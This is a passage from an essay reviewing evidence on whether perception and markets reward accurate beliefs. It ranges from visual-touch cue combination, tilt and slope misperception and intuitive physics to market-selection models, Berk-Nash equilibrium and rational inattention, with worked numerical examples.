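The amount of noise changed at random from trial to trial, and each presentation of a ridge lasted one second, so people must have adjusted the weights they gave to sight and touch within that second. They got no feedback, and none of them noticed that the two heights differed. They may not have calculated the weights. Ernst and Banks point out that if noise spreads activity over more of the neurons that respond to visible height, multiplying those neurons' responses by the responses of the touch neurons has the same effect as weighting the two senses.

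Helbig and Ernst (2007) extended the finding from size to shape in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that experiments with nearly optimal results used visual and touch signals that came from the same place. In their own experiment, people were less precise when the signals came from different places, which makes sense because the signals might then belong to different objects.

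The formula accounts only for noise. If touch always overestimates height by 5 mm and gets a fifth of the weight, the combined estimate is 1 mm too high, however well the person chooses the weights.

### Lines that look more upright than they are

Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than slanted ones, even in natural scenes. An agent with an accurate model of this should use it when a line is hard to see. For example, if a blurred image fits a line at 10 or 20 degrees from vertical equally well, and lines at 10 degrees are twice as common, the odds are two to one that the line is at 10 degrees.

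Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli looked for this effect in 2011. They showed five people pairs of arrays of small striped patches and asked which array was tilted further clockwise. The patches in an array either all had the same tilt or varied widely around an average. People saw the varied arrays as closer to horizontal or vertical, by up to 12 degrees, than uniform arrays with the same average tilt. From these errors the researchers worked out how common each person's visual system assumed each orientation to be. These assumed distributions nearly matched the distribution of edge orientations in a large collection of photographs. For the pooled answers, a model using the distribution from the photographs predicted people's choices better than one using a distribution fitted to those choices.

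People's perception of tilt is biased because they have an accurate model of how common each tilt is. Someone who assumed all tilts were equally common would show little or no bias but would make larger errors on average.

People also distinguish common orientations more finely. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports that behaviour and brain activity follow a similar pattern in this respect. It uses a theory in which

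p(θ) ∝ √J(θ),

where p(θ) is how often orientation θ occurs and J(θ), called the Fisher information, measures how well nerve cells distinguish it from its neighbours. The smallest tilt a person can detect is proportional to 1/√J. If vertical edges are twice as common as diagonal ones, people should therefore be able to detect a tilt half as large near the vertical. Laughlin found much the same arrangement in flies, whose cells make their finest distinctions among the commonest contrasts.

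Experience may supply some of this knowledge. According to *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes*, horizontal and vertical edges already dominate what babies see at three weeks old, and kittens raised seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines later behaved as if blind to the other kind. These findings don't rule out an inherited preference as well.

### Cakes, films and pharaohs

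This kind of knowledge extends beyond vision. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 students questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had earned $10 million so far, and compared their answers with the real distributions from public records.

The best prediction depends on the kind of quantity. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 75 years, so 75 is a sensible guess for a man of 18 or 39, while a man of 75 should get a few more years. Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. If someone is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its takings, and it has earned t so far, the probability that its total will exceed T is

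(t/T)^γ,

where γ describes how rare the big successes are. Setting this probability to one half gives T = 2^(1/γ) × t, which for real films is about 1.5t. A film that has earned $6 million should therefore reach about $9 million, and one that has earned $40 million about $60 million. For the terms of members of the US House of Representatives, the best guess is the time served so far plus a constant.

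The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best predictions for life spans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and terms in the House. They were also close for the baking times of cakes, which follow no simple curve. The students guessed too high for the reigns of pharaohs. The best prediction for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years is that he will rule for another 6.5 years. But when Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical reign lasted, the median answer was 30 years. Someone who believes that should predict another 12.4 years. Students seem to have known the right kind of distribution but not its average, perhaps because they were thinking of modern monarchs.

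An accurate median doesn't prove that each student had an accurate model. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadi Homaei showed that the group's answers would look much the same if each student remembered only two examples of each thing, because individual errors cancel out when answers are combined. Stephan Lewandowsky, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish tested this in 2009 by using each person's answer to set that person's next question. After many rounds, the answers should reflect the person's beliefs about the whole distribution. The results didn't fit a model in which people rely on a few remembered examples, so individuals probably know more than Mozer and colleagues supposed.

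### Why hills look steep

People are much worse at judging slopes. *Things are looking (farther) up* reports that people usually overestimate slopes by 5 to 25 degrees. In a 1995 study by Dennis Proffitt and colleagues, people judged a 5-degree hill to be about 20 degrees and a 10-degree hill to be about 30.

Proffitt's explanation is that people see hills partly in terms of the effort of climbing them. *Multiscale Enaction Model (MEM)* quotes him as saying that what one sees also depends on "one’s purposes, physiological state, and emotions". Bhalla and Proffitt (1999), in *Visual–motor recalibration in geographical slant perception*, reported that hills looked steeper to people who were wearing a heavy backpack, tired, unfit, or old and in poor health. This would make slope perception a little like Hoffman's interface, because what people see would partly reflect the effort of acting.

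But participants who put on a heavy backpack before judging a hill's slope can guess what the experiment is about. Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, tested whether this guess explained the result. They told some participants, as a cover story, that the backpack held equipment for recording muscle activity. Those who believed the story gave the same slope estimates as people with no backpack. The highest estimates came from participants who had guessed the purpose and thought the backpack had affected them.

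Proffitt (2009), in *Affordances matter in geographical slant perception*, replied that Durgin's group had used a ramp two metres long, which nobody would find tiring to climb, whereas the original participants had looked at large hills. Durgin, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Psychology Of Perception Experiments*, then used a large outdoor hill and concluded that the social pressure of the experiment might still be the main cause of the backpack effect. The evidence now favours Durgin's explanation, though it doesn't settle whether age or poor health changes how hills look. If the backpack changes only what people report, the effect is no evidence against Berke and colleagues' assumption that perception stays the same when goals change.

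Even if the distortion occurred, it might not be useful. *How "Paternalistic" Is Spatial Perception?* describes Proffitt's theory as one in which vision misleads people for their own good, and argues that wearing a backpack does not and could not make hills look steeper. Suppose a load adds 20 percent to the effort of a climb. A walker who sees the true slope and knows her load will expect 20 percent more effort. If the load also made the hill look 20 percent more tiring, she would expect 44 percent more, and might turn back from a climb she could manage.

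### Exaggerated angles

Frank Durgin and Zhi Li proposed a different explanation for why hills look steep, which is that people exaggerate many angles near the horizontal. *Things are looking (farther) up* describes an experiment in which people in an open field looked at targets and estimated the angle of their gaze. Their estimates rose by about 1.5 degrees for each real degree, so they took 30 degrees for about 45. People made a similar error when they didn't have to give a number. Those asked to find the direction halfway between horizontal and vertical chose 31 degrees on average, rather than 45.

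A factor of 1.5 would make a 10-degree hill look like 15 degrees, well short of 30. The theory can explain the rest only if people also exaggerate the tilt of the ground relative to their line of sight. *Scale Expansion In The Estimation Of Slant* reports that, for downhill slopes, the two exaggerations together predicted how steep the ground looked.

The same paper suggests that the exaggeration may help people move more accurately by letting them register angles more finely. If the brain's record of an angle varies at random by one unit, stretching each degree from one unit to 1.5 reduces the smallest difference the brain can reliably register from about one degree to about two thirds of a degree. This works only if the noise arises after the stretching. There isn't enough room to stretch every angle, and in this theory the extra precision is near the horizontal, where most of the ground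 ahead of a walker lies. According to a comment under Leiter's post, a 2019 paper by Adrienne Prettyman collects other cases in which systematic errors in spatial vision improve discrimination.

Exaggerated angles should also make distances look short. Someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground looks down by 9.1 degrees to see a spot 10 metres away. If this feels like 13.6 degrees, the spot will seem only 6.6 metres away. People do tend to underestimate distances this way, yet they can walk to a target with their eyes closed and stop in roughly the right place. *Angular scale expansion theory and the misperception of egocentric distance* explains that people adjust their actions to the scale on which they see space. If 10 metres looks like 6.6 and walking 10 metres also feels like 6.6, the walker will stop at the target. Similarly, ants that wore stilts on both the outward and return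 journeys found their nests.

*Do Children Demonstrate Biases In Space Perception Consistent With Angular Expansion?* (Scheibmeir, Deab and colleagues, 2016) found a similar exaggeration in children. A study of adults aged 18 to 72, *Efficient Coding Provides A Better Account Of Systematic Biases* (2015), also favours this theory over one based on people's ability to act. But the scale isn't completely fixed. *Influence of Perceptual-Motor Calibration on the Perception of Geographical Slope* found that people's slope estimates changed with the optic flow (the streaming of the scene past a moving person) they had just experienced.

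### Falling towers and curving balls

A person catching a ball has to allow for gravity, which *How long did it last?* describes as one of the regularities that perception takes for granted. That assumption is correct on Earth, but in 2001 Joseph McIntyre and colleagues reported that astronauts in orbit got ready to catch a ball too early, as if gravity were speeding it up.

People do worse when they have to predict motion on paper. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked what path a ball would take after leaving the tube. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. But for a spiral tube, about half of the students drew a path that kept curving, and many of those who made mistakes had studied physics. Mary Kaiser and colleagues later found that people did better when asked about water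 coming out of a curled hose, and that they could often recognise the right path in an animation.

In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people predict events by roughly simulating them in their heads, much as a video game calculates what will happen to a pile of boxes. The simulation uses approximately correct physics but starts from uncertain estimates of where the objects are. If the centre of a block is 2 mm inside the edge of the block below, the block will stay up. But if a viewer's sense of position has a standard deviation of 5 mm, the block will fall in 34 percent of her simulations, so she will think the tower is risky even though her physics is correct. When people judged whether towers of ten blocks would fall, their answers correlated at about 0.9 with the noisy simulation and only about 0.6 with what actually happened to the towers.

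In 2020, Ethan Ludwin-Peery, Neil Bramley, Ernest Davis and Todd Gureckis found errors in people's judgments that a mental simulation of physics shouldn't produce. People watched videos of moving objects and judged how likely a single event was, such as one object hitting another, or how likely two events were to happen together. They consistently rated both events happening together as more likely than one of them. If a ball hits a wall in 40 of 100 simulations, it can't hit the wall and then fall into a hole in more than 40. Noise in the simulations could produce this mistake occasionally, but not consistently.

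In 2021 Ilona Bass and colleagues defended the idea that people predict physical events by simulating them, suggesting that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant. A question that mentions a second event may make someone include an object she would otherwise have left out, and that object may make the first event more likely in her simulation. Their model fitted people's errors well, and it is consistent with Balaban and Ullman's 2025 finding that people may be able to move only one imagined object at a time. But a simulation that leaves out different objects for different questions does not give one consistent set of probabilities.

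### Understanding a zip

People can also be wrong about how good their models are. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and many said they were surprised at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

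The illusion was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, and almost absent for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. People were more overconfident about devices with many visible parts, perhaps because they mistook being able to look at a mechanism for remembering how it works.

In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated an earlier study in preregistered experiments that asked people to explain how political policies work. They found the same drop in how well people thought they understood the policies. The earlier study had also reported that people's opinions became more moderate after explaining, but this didn't replicate. So trying to explain something can show people that they understand it less well than they thought without changing what they want to do about it.

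### Feedback, practice and action

People may judge accurately when they find out the right answer, when they face the question often, or when they act on their answer instead of only reporting it. A rough classification shows how well each of these three explanations separates the accurate judgements from the inaccurate ones.

| Judgement | Accuracy | Do people find out the answer? | How common is it? | Does it guide action? |
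|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, from sight and touch | Good | Often | Very | Yes |
| Life spans and film takings | Good | Often | Fairly | Seldom |
| Reigns of pharaohs | Too high | Seldom | Rare | No |
| Slope of a hill | Much too steep | Not in degrees | Very | Yes |
| Path of a ball from a curved tube | Often wrong | Seldom | Rare | Seldom |
| How a zip works | Less than people think | Seldom | Zips are common, explaining them is rare | No |

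How often people encounter something alone explains little about how accurately they judge or understand it. Hills are common, and people still misjudge them. In 2006 Rebecca Lawson asked people about the design of bicycles, and many made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels. Experts made fewer of these mistakes but still made some. Riding a bicycle every day teaches people to balance and steer but seldom requires them to know where the chain goes.

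People aren't reliably more accurate when they act than when they report. When they match the slope of a hill by tilting a board with an unseen hand, they are much more accurate than when they describe it in words, and Bhalla and Proffitt found that wearing a backpack didn't affect such visually guided actions. But in 2010 Durgin and colleagues showed that people set the board far too shallow even for a surface within reach, which they judged fairly well by gesturing with a free hand. Their settings for hills may be nearly right only because two errors cancel. People can also act on a false belief. When McCloskey and Deborah Kohl asked people to send a puck through a curved channel without touching its sides, some swung it in an arc before letting go, expecting it to keep curving. Reports can also be accurate, as when the students predicted life spans and film takings well on a questionnaire.

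Feedback explains these cases best, provided it is about the particular quantity being judged. Students hear how long people live and how much films earn, but not how long pharaohs reigned. People who bake biscuits find out whether they know how, but people who use a zip never have to check their idea of how it works. Most people have watched water leave a hose, but few have watched a ball leave a spiral tube. The fall in Rozenblit and Keil's ratings is more direct evidence, because trying to explain a device gave people feedback they had lacked a few minutes earlier.

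However, feedback doesn't explain where an error comes from. A walker learns from every climb how tiring a hill is and how high to lift her feet. She can learn both without judging the hill's angle correctly, so she never corrects her exaggerated sense of its steepness. This doesn't explain why a gentle slope looks too steep rather than too shallow, though Durgin's theory offers a reason. Feedback also won't remove a bias that reduces total error, such as the tendency to see a blurred line as more upright than it is.

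## Whether markets reward accurate beliefs

Economists have their own version of the argument that survival favors accurate beliefs. A firm that misjudges its market can go bankrupt. Firms and traders that make bad decisions lose money to competitors, so those that remain should behave, or perhaps even think, as if they understood the economy.

### Firms that act as if they had calculated

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of the travellers knows where the petrol is. Those still driving picked the right road by luck, though an observer might call them wise.

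The same reasoning works for firms. Suppose one bakery uses ten workers and two ovens, and another uses six workers and four ovens. Each day, each bakery takes in $450 and pays $50 per oven. When a worker costs $20 a day, both make a profit. If wages rise to $40, the first bakery's costs rise to $500 and it closes, while the second bakery's rise to $440 and it stays open. The average number of workers per oven falls, as textbook economics predicts, even if both owners say truthfully that they never adjust their staff when wages change.

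Alchian thought that firms survive by making some profit, not the largest possible profit, and that they only have to do better than their actual competitors. He also warned against treating a firm's long survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

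Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that economists may assume that firms maximise their returns, because firms that behave as if they do so prosper and expand, while others shrink. In a passage that the website Evonomics reprints, he compared firms to expert billiard players, who play as if they knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. Nobody thinks they do the calculations, but they wouldn't be experts if they couldn't get much the same results.

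Even if Friedman is right about what firms do, it doesn't follow that their owners have accurate beliefs. The player who makes the shot may have false beliefs about physics, and the surviving bakery's owner may have bought her extra ovens because she liked the colour. Alchian's argument gives less reason than Friedman's to expect the best possible behaviour, because competition can select only from what firms have tried. He compared a firm that improves by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without reaching the top of the mound.

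### Betting on wet years

In financial markets, people trade directly on their beliefs, so accuracy should matter more. Suppose 70 percent of years are wet. Ann believes the figure is 60 percent, and Ben believes it is 50. Each has $100, and they can trade two claims, one that pays $1 if the year is wet and one that pays $1 if it is dry. Both want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run, so, like Kelly's gambler, they divide their money between the two claims in proportion to their own probabilities.

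Ann spends $60 on wet claims and Ben spends $50. With $200 to be paid out, a wet claim costs 55 cents. If the year is wet, Ann has $109 and Ben has $91. If it is dry, Ann has $89 and Ben has $111. Each year multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability he gave to it. The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises on average by

KL(truth, Ben) − KL(truth, Ann) = 0.082 − 0.022 = 0.061 nats a year before rounding,

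where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determined how fast a lineage with false beliefs falls behind. After 100 years, Ann will typically be more than 400 times as rich as Ben.

QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* explains that the traders' shares of the wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would if she initially thought Ann and Ben were equally likely to be right. Prices follow that Bayesian's forecasts. As Ann's share approaches 100 percent, the price of a wet claim approaches 60 cents. Ann gains the wealth because her model is less wrong than Ben's, but it is still wrong, so the price stays 10 cents below the 70 cents that the true probability implies.

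QuantEcon also simulates two traders who are both wrong about how income varies. Their beliefs diverge from the truth by 0.073 and 0.281. They start with equal shares, and after 100 periods the less wrong trader has 92 percent of total consumption on average.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that when traders all save by the same fixed rule, those with inaccurate predictions can end up richest if nobody invests for the fastest growth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, extended this work by letting traders choose how much to save. He found that among equally patient traders, the most accurate prosper and the others are driven out of the market.

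Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* that in an economy with complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event, survival depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. A trader who learns by Bayes' rule and whose hypotheses include the truth drives out one whose hypotheses exclude it. Among Bayesians who can all learn the truth, those with fewer quantities to estimate have an advantage because they lose less while they learn.

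Prices can become less accurate as wealth moves to the trader with the most accurate beliefs. Suppose Ann's rival is Cal, who thinks that 80 percent of years are wet. While they are equally rich, their errors cancel and a wet claim costs 70 cents, which matches the true probability. But Cal's belief has a divergence of 0.028 from that probability and Ann's has 0.022, so Ann slowly wins his money and the price drifts down to 60 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this criticism of earlier models and examines markets where some traders partly adjust their beliefs toward the market consensus, which can allow opposite biases to keep canceling out.

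### Patience, time and missing markets

Suppose a trader, Dora, knows the true odds but spends 5 percent of her wealth each year, while Ann spends only 2 percent. Ann's lower spending raises her wealth's growth rate relative to Dora's by ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.031 nats a year, and her false belief lowers it by 0.022, so Ann ends up with all the wealth.

Selection can also be very slow. If Dora and Ann were equally thrifty and Ann put the share of wet years at 65 percent, her disadvantage would be 0.0056 nats a year, and Dora would typically need about 400 years to become ten times as rich. Because that is longer than a lifetime, selection would have to work through firms, family fortunes or a succession of people with the same beliefs.

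Blume and Easley show that accuracy no longer guarantees survival when markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't bet on some outcomes, such as the weather. Suppose the only investment is a share in a farm, so every dollar saved earns the same return. A trader who overrates the farm may save 96 percent of her wealth each year, while one who judges it correctly saves 95 percent. Starting with equal wealth, the optimist is nearly three times as rich after a century. If optimism instead made her save less, because she felt she could afford to spend more, she would end up poorer than the accurate trader. Attitudes to risk and saving therefore affect who survives in incomplete markets.

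*Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) simulates a market in which traders can borrow only against collateral. Traders with mistaken expectations survive in this market. Collateral rules can protect such traders from their own errors by stopping them from betting everything.

### Risk that pays

Economists call people who trade on mistaken beliefs "noise traders." *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) found that noise traders who underestimate risk can earn more on average than rational investors and may come to own most of the wealth.

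Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe bond, with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 percent). A standard formula says that an investor should put this fraction of her wealth in shares:

extra return / (risk aversion × variance),

where risk aversion measures how much she dislikes variation in her wealth. The long-run growth of her wealth above the safe rate is the fraction times 0.06, minus half its square times 0.04. For three investors with a risk aversion of 3, the results are as follows.

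| Belief about the variance | Wealth in shares | Growth above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 2.5% a year |
| Half the true value | 100% | 4.0% a year |
| One sixth of the true value | 300%, with borrowed money | 0% |

After a century, an investor who thinks the variance is half its true value will typically be about four and a half times as rich as an accurate one. Both dislike risk equally, but the accurate investor knowingly gives up some growth to limit it, while the other underestimates how much risk she is taking. The second investor's error makes her richer but not better off by her own standards. An error three times as large removes the advantage in wealth.

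This calculation assumes that the mistaken investors are too few to affect prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, reject that assumption and let prices respond to everyone's trades. In their model, two traders each start with half of a stock that pays once, at the end, and neither spends anything before then. One knows how fast the dividend is growing, and the other overestimates its growth rate by a constant amount e. From the formula that Kogan and colleagues give for the final shares, the mistaken trader ends up with nearly everything over a long horizon if

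0 < e < 2 × (risk aversion − 1) × variance.

With a risk aversion of 3 and a variance of 0.04, the upper limit on optimism is 16 percentage points a year, so even a very optimistic trader can win, though a pessimistic one always loses. If risk aversion is 1, as it is for Ann and Ben, the limit is zero and any error leads to ruin. Traders in Sandroni's and in Blume and Easley's models do worse with false beliefs because they also consume along the way.

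### Saving one's way out of extinction

Borovička's *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (2013), the draft of an article published in 2020, keeps complete markets and equal patience but separates how much people dislike risk from how unwilling they are to postpone spending. The usual models describe both with a single number. Many economists adopt preferences that separate the two because they fit asset prices better.

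When a trader has lost nearly all her wealth, prices reflect the other trader's beliefs. If she disagrees with him, some assets look underpriced to her, so she expects a high return. If she readily postpones spending for a higher return, she will save more than he does. She may then "outsave" her extinction, as Borovička puts it, because her saving adds to her wealth faster than her bad bets reduce it.

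QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives formulas for the growth of a nearly ruined trader's wealth. Suppose total income has a standard deviation of 2 percent a year, and two traders each have a risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of 1.5, so they postpone spending fairly readily. One trader overestimates growth by 0.4 percentage points, and the other is accurate. When the optimistic trader is nearly ruined, her wealth grows 0.64 points a year faster than the accurate trader's. Holding more of the risky asset accounts for 0.24 points of this difference, and saving more accounts for 0.40. When the accurate trader is nearly ruined, his wealth grows 0.40 points a year faster than hers. Neither trader ever disappears, because whichever one is nearly ruined gains on the other.

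A smaller error by the optimistic trader does more damage to the accurate one. If she overestimates growth by only 0.2 points, her wealth still recovers whenever she is nearly ruined, but his no longer does. His wealth falls behind hers by 0.03 points a year, and in the very long run he disappears from the market, because the prices she sets are too close to his own view to offer him bargains worth saving for.

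Accurate traders can still win with these preferences. Two traders with different beliefs can coexist only if risk aversion is greater than one divided by the elasticity. Borovička argues that many of the parameter values economists use to explain asset prices meet this condition. Whether markets select true beliefs therefore depends on how people trade off risk against delay, which is unrelated to the accuracy of their beliefs.

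### Small fortunes and large effects on prices

Friedman thought that irrational traders would lose their money and so stop affecting prices. Kogan and colleagues show that losing their money doesn't necessarily stop them from affecting prices. In their simplest example, a stock pays a dividend between 0 and 1, with higher dividends more likely, and a bond always pays 1. If everyone has the same beliefs and a risk aversion of 1, the stock costs half as much as the bond.

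Suppose the economy also has a trader who wants nearly all of its income whenever the dividend is below 0.01, and a very small fixed amount otherwise. By Kogan and colleagues' formulas, this trader needs only about 3 percent of total wealth, yet lowers the stock price from 0.50 to 0.25. A trader who did the same for dividends below 0.001 would need about 0.3 percent and would still halve the price.

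If the dividend were very low, the others would have almost nothing left to live on, so they will pay a great deal for a little extra income in that case. The bond provides that income and the stock doesn't, so the stock loses value relative to the bond. In Kogan and colleagues' main model, a pessimist who bets on disasters can likewise keep prices far from their rational level long after losing most of his wealth.

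Noise traders can also affect prices by deterring better-informed traders. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes a rational trader who buys an underpriced share but risks having to sell it after other people's mistaken beliefs have pushed the price even lower. This risk makes her bet cautiously, so the share stays mispriced.

### A wrong demand curve that fits the data

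Ann's belief about the weather is fixed in these examples. A firm that revises its beliefs as data come in can also stay wrong if its model is misspecified. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes where such learning can end. In this equilibrium, each person takes the best action given her belief, and that belief has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth among those she considers possible. The data depend on what she does, so her action helps determine which belief fits best.

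Suppose a shopkeeper sells lamps that cost her nothing to make. At a price of p dollars, she sells an average of 40 − 2p lamps a week, with some random variation. Her best price is $10, at which she sells an average of 20 lamps a week and brings in $200. But she is certain that raising the price by a dollar loses her only one sale a week, so she thinks she sells an average of a − p lamps and tries to learn a. Given a, she thinks the best price is a/2.

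She starts at $10 and sells 20 lamps, so she concludes that a is 30 and raises the price to $15. She expects to sell 15 lamps but sells 10. She takes this to mean that demand has been weaker than she thought, lowers a to 25 and charges $12.50. Her next prices are $13.75 and about $13.13, and they settle where

p = a/2 and a − p = 40 − 2p.

The solution is a price of $13.33, with *a* at 26.67. At that price she expects to sell 13.33 lamps a week, and on average she does, so her model fits her sales perfectly and the divergence is zero. But she takes in $178 a week, 11 percent less than she could, and she will never discover this if she keeps charging the price that looks best to her.

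The seller would discover her mistake if she tried different prices and estimated from the data how much each dollar matters. But her model fixes that amount in advance, so she sees no reason to experiment. If her rent is $150 a week and no competitor opens nearby, she can stay in business indefinitely. Esponda and Pouzo don't require her beliefs to fit the data perfectly. In other cases, even the best belief she considers fits badly, and she might notice this if she tested the whole model.

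### Which errors resist invasion

A wrong model that holds up against its own data may or may not lose to a better one. Suppose each generation learns from data the previous one produced, and models that lead to better actions become more common. A population with a wrong model can then resist a mutant whose model fits the data better, if the better fit leads the mutant to a worse action.

A business with more accurate beliefs can make less money than one whose errors cancel out. For example, a baker might have 100 customers a day, each buying one loaf, but believe that she has 90 and that a tenth of her loaves go missing before she can sell them, when none do. She bakes 100 loaves, which is exactly right. A rival who also believes that loaves go missing but knows the true number of customers bakes 111 and throws 11 away, so she makes less money. A rival who corrected both errors would do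 no better than the first baker.

*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) considers people who play a game repeatedly against random opponents and learn from the results. It finds that people with a wrong model can sometimes invade a society where everyone has the correct one. Learning from data makes this possible in more cases, because the invaders' beliefs adjust to their circumstances instead of staying fixed.

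In a market with two sellers, a mistaken belief can raise a seller's profit. Suppose the price is $12 minus $1 for each unit they sell between them, and production is free. If both sellers are accurate, they sell 4 units each and earn $16 each. Suppose instead that one of them wrongly believes each unit lowers the price by only 50 cents, and fits the rest of her model to the data. She sells 6 units, and an accurate rival who knows this cuts back to 3. The price is then $3, as her fitted model predicts, and she earns $18.

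| Earnings | Against an accurate seller | Against a mistaken seller |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate seller | $16 | $9 |
| Mistaken seller | $18 | $11.52 |

The mistaken seller earns more whether her opponent is accurate or mistaken, so her model spreads until everyone has it, and then everyone earns less than when they were all accurate. As with Johnson and Fowler's overconfident animals, the false belief helps because it makes rivals back down. It would bring no benefit if rivals couldn't tell whom they faced, or if the market had so many sellers that no single one affected the price.

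### Accuracy, profit and attention

The whole chain from a firm's beliefs to its survival is hard to observe. Suppose researchers compared firms' forecasts of economic growth with their accounts, and found that firms whose forecasts were too high or too low earned less than firms that forecast accurately.

A finding that firms with more accurate forecasts earn more would support the claim that accuracy leads to success, which is also part of the argument from survival to true belief. But this would be a correlation, and a well-managed firm may both forecast better and earn more for other reasons. Also, by Alchian's standard, a firm needs only some profit to survive, so one that forecasts badly and earns less can last for decades.

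A manager can be badly wrong about the economy and keep her job if the error hardly affects her decisions. Alchian thought firms often copy rules that seem to have worked for others, such as a customary markup on costs. A manager who sets prices that way may seldom use an inflation forecast.

Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention describes when such ignorance is reasonable. Sims assumed that people can take in only a limited amount of information at a time, and that they direct their attention where it is most useful to them.

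Suppose a firm loses $1,000 a year for each unit of squared error (in percentage points) in its estimate of inflation, and each bit of information about inflation takes $5,500 worth of a manager's time. By the rate–distortion formula, the total loss is smallest when the squared error that remains is

5,500 / (2 × 1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 4,

provided that the variance of inflation, σ², is greater than 4. If inflation usually stays within about a point of its average, σ² is 1, and the manager should ignore it and lose $1,000 a year. If inflation becomes unstable and σ² rises to 16, ignoring it loses the firm $16,000. The manager should then acquire one bit, which reduces the total loss to about $9,500.

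The theory therefore predicts that people will know more about inflation when it is unstable. Researchers could test this by telling people the latest figure and measuring how much they revise their expectations. People who had been following inflation would already know the figure and should hardly revise their expectations, while those who had been ignoring it should revise theirs considerably.

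Rational inattention can explain why a manager knows little about inflation when it is low and stable, but it doesn't easily explain why the manager's estimates would be biased. In Sims's theory, an inattentive person relies on her prior, which is correct on average. If inflation had stayed near 2 percent for decades and inattentive managers typically guessed 5, their prior would be wrong. Firms that seldom use an inflation forecast have little opportunity to discover such an error.
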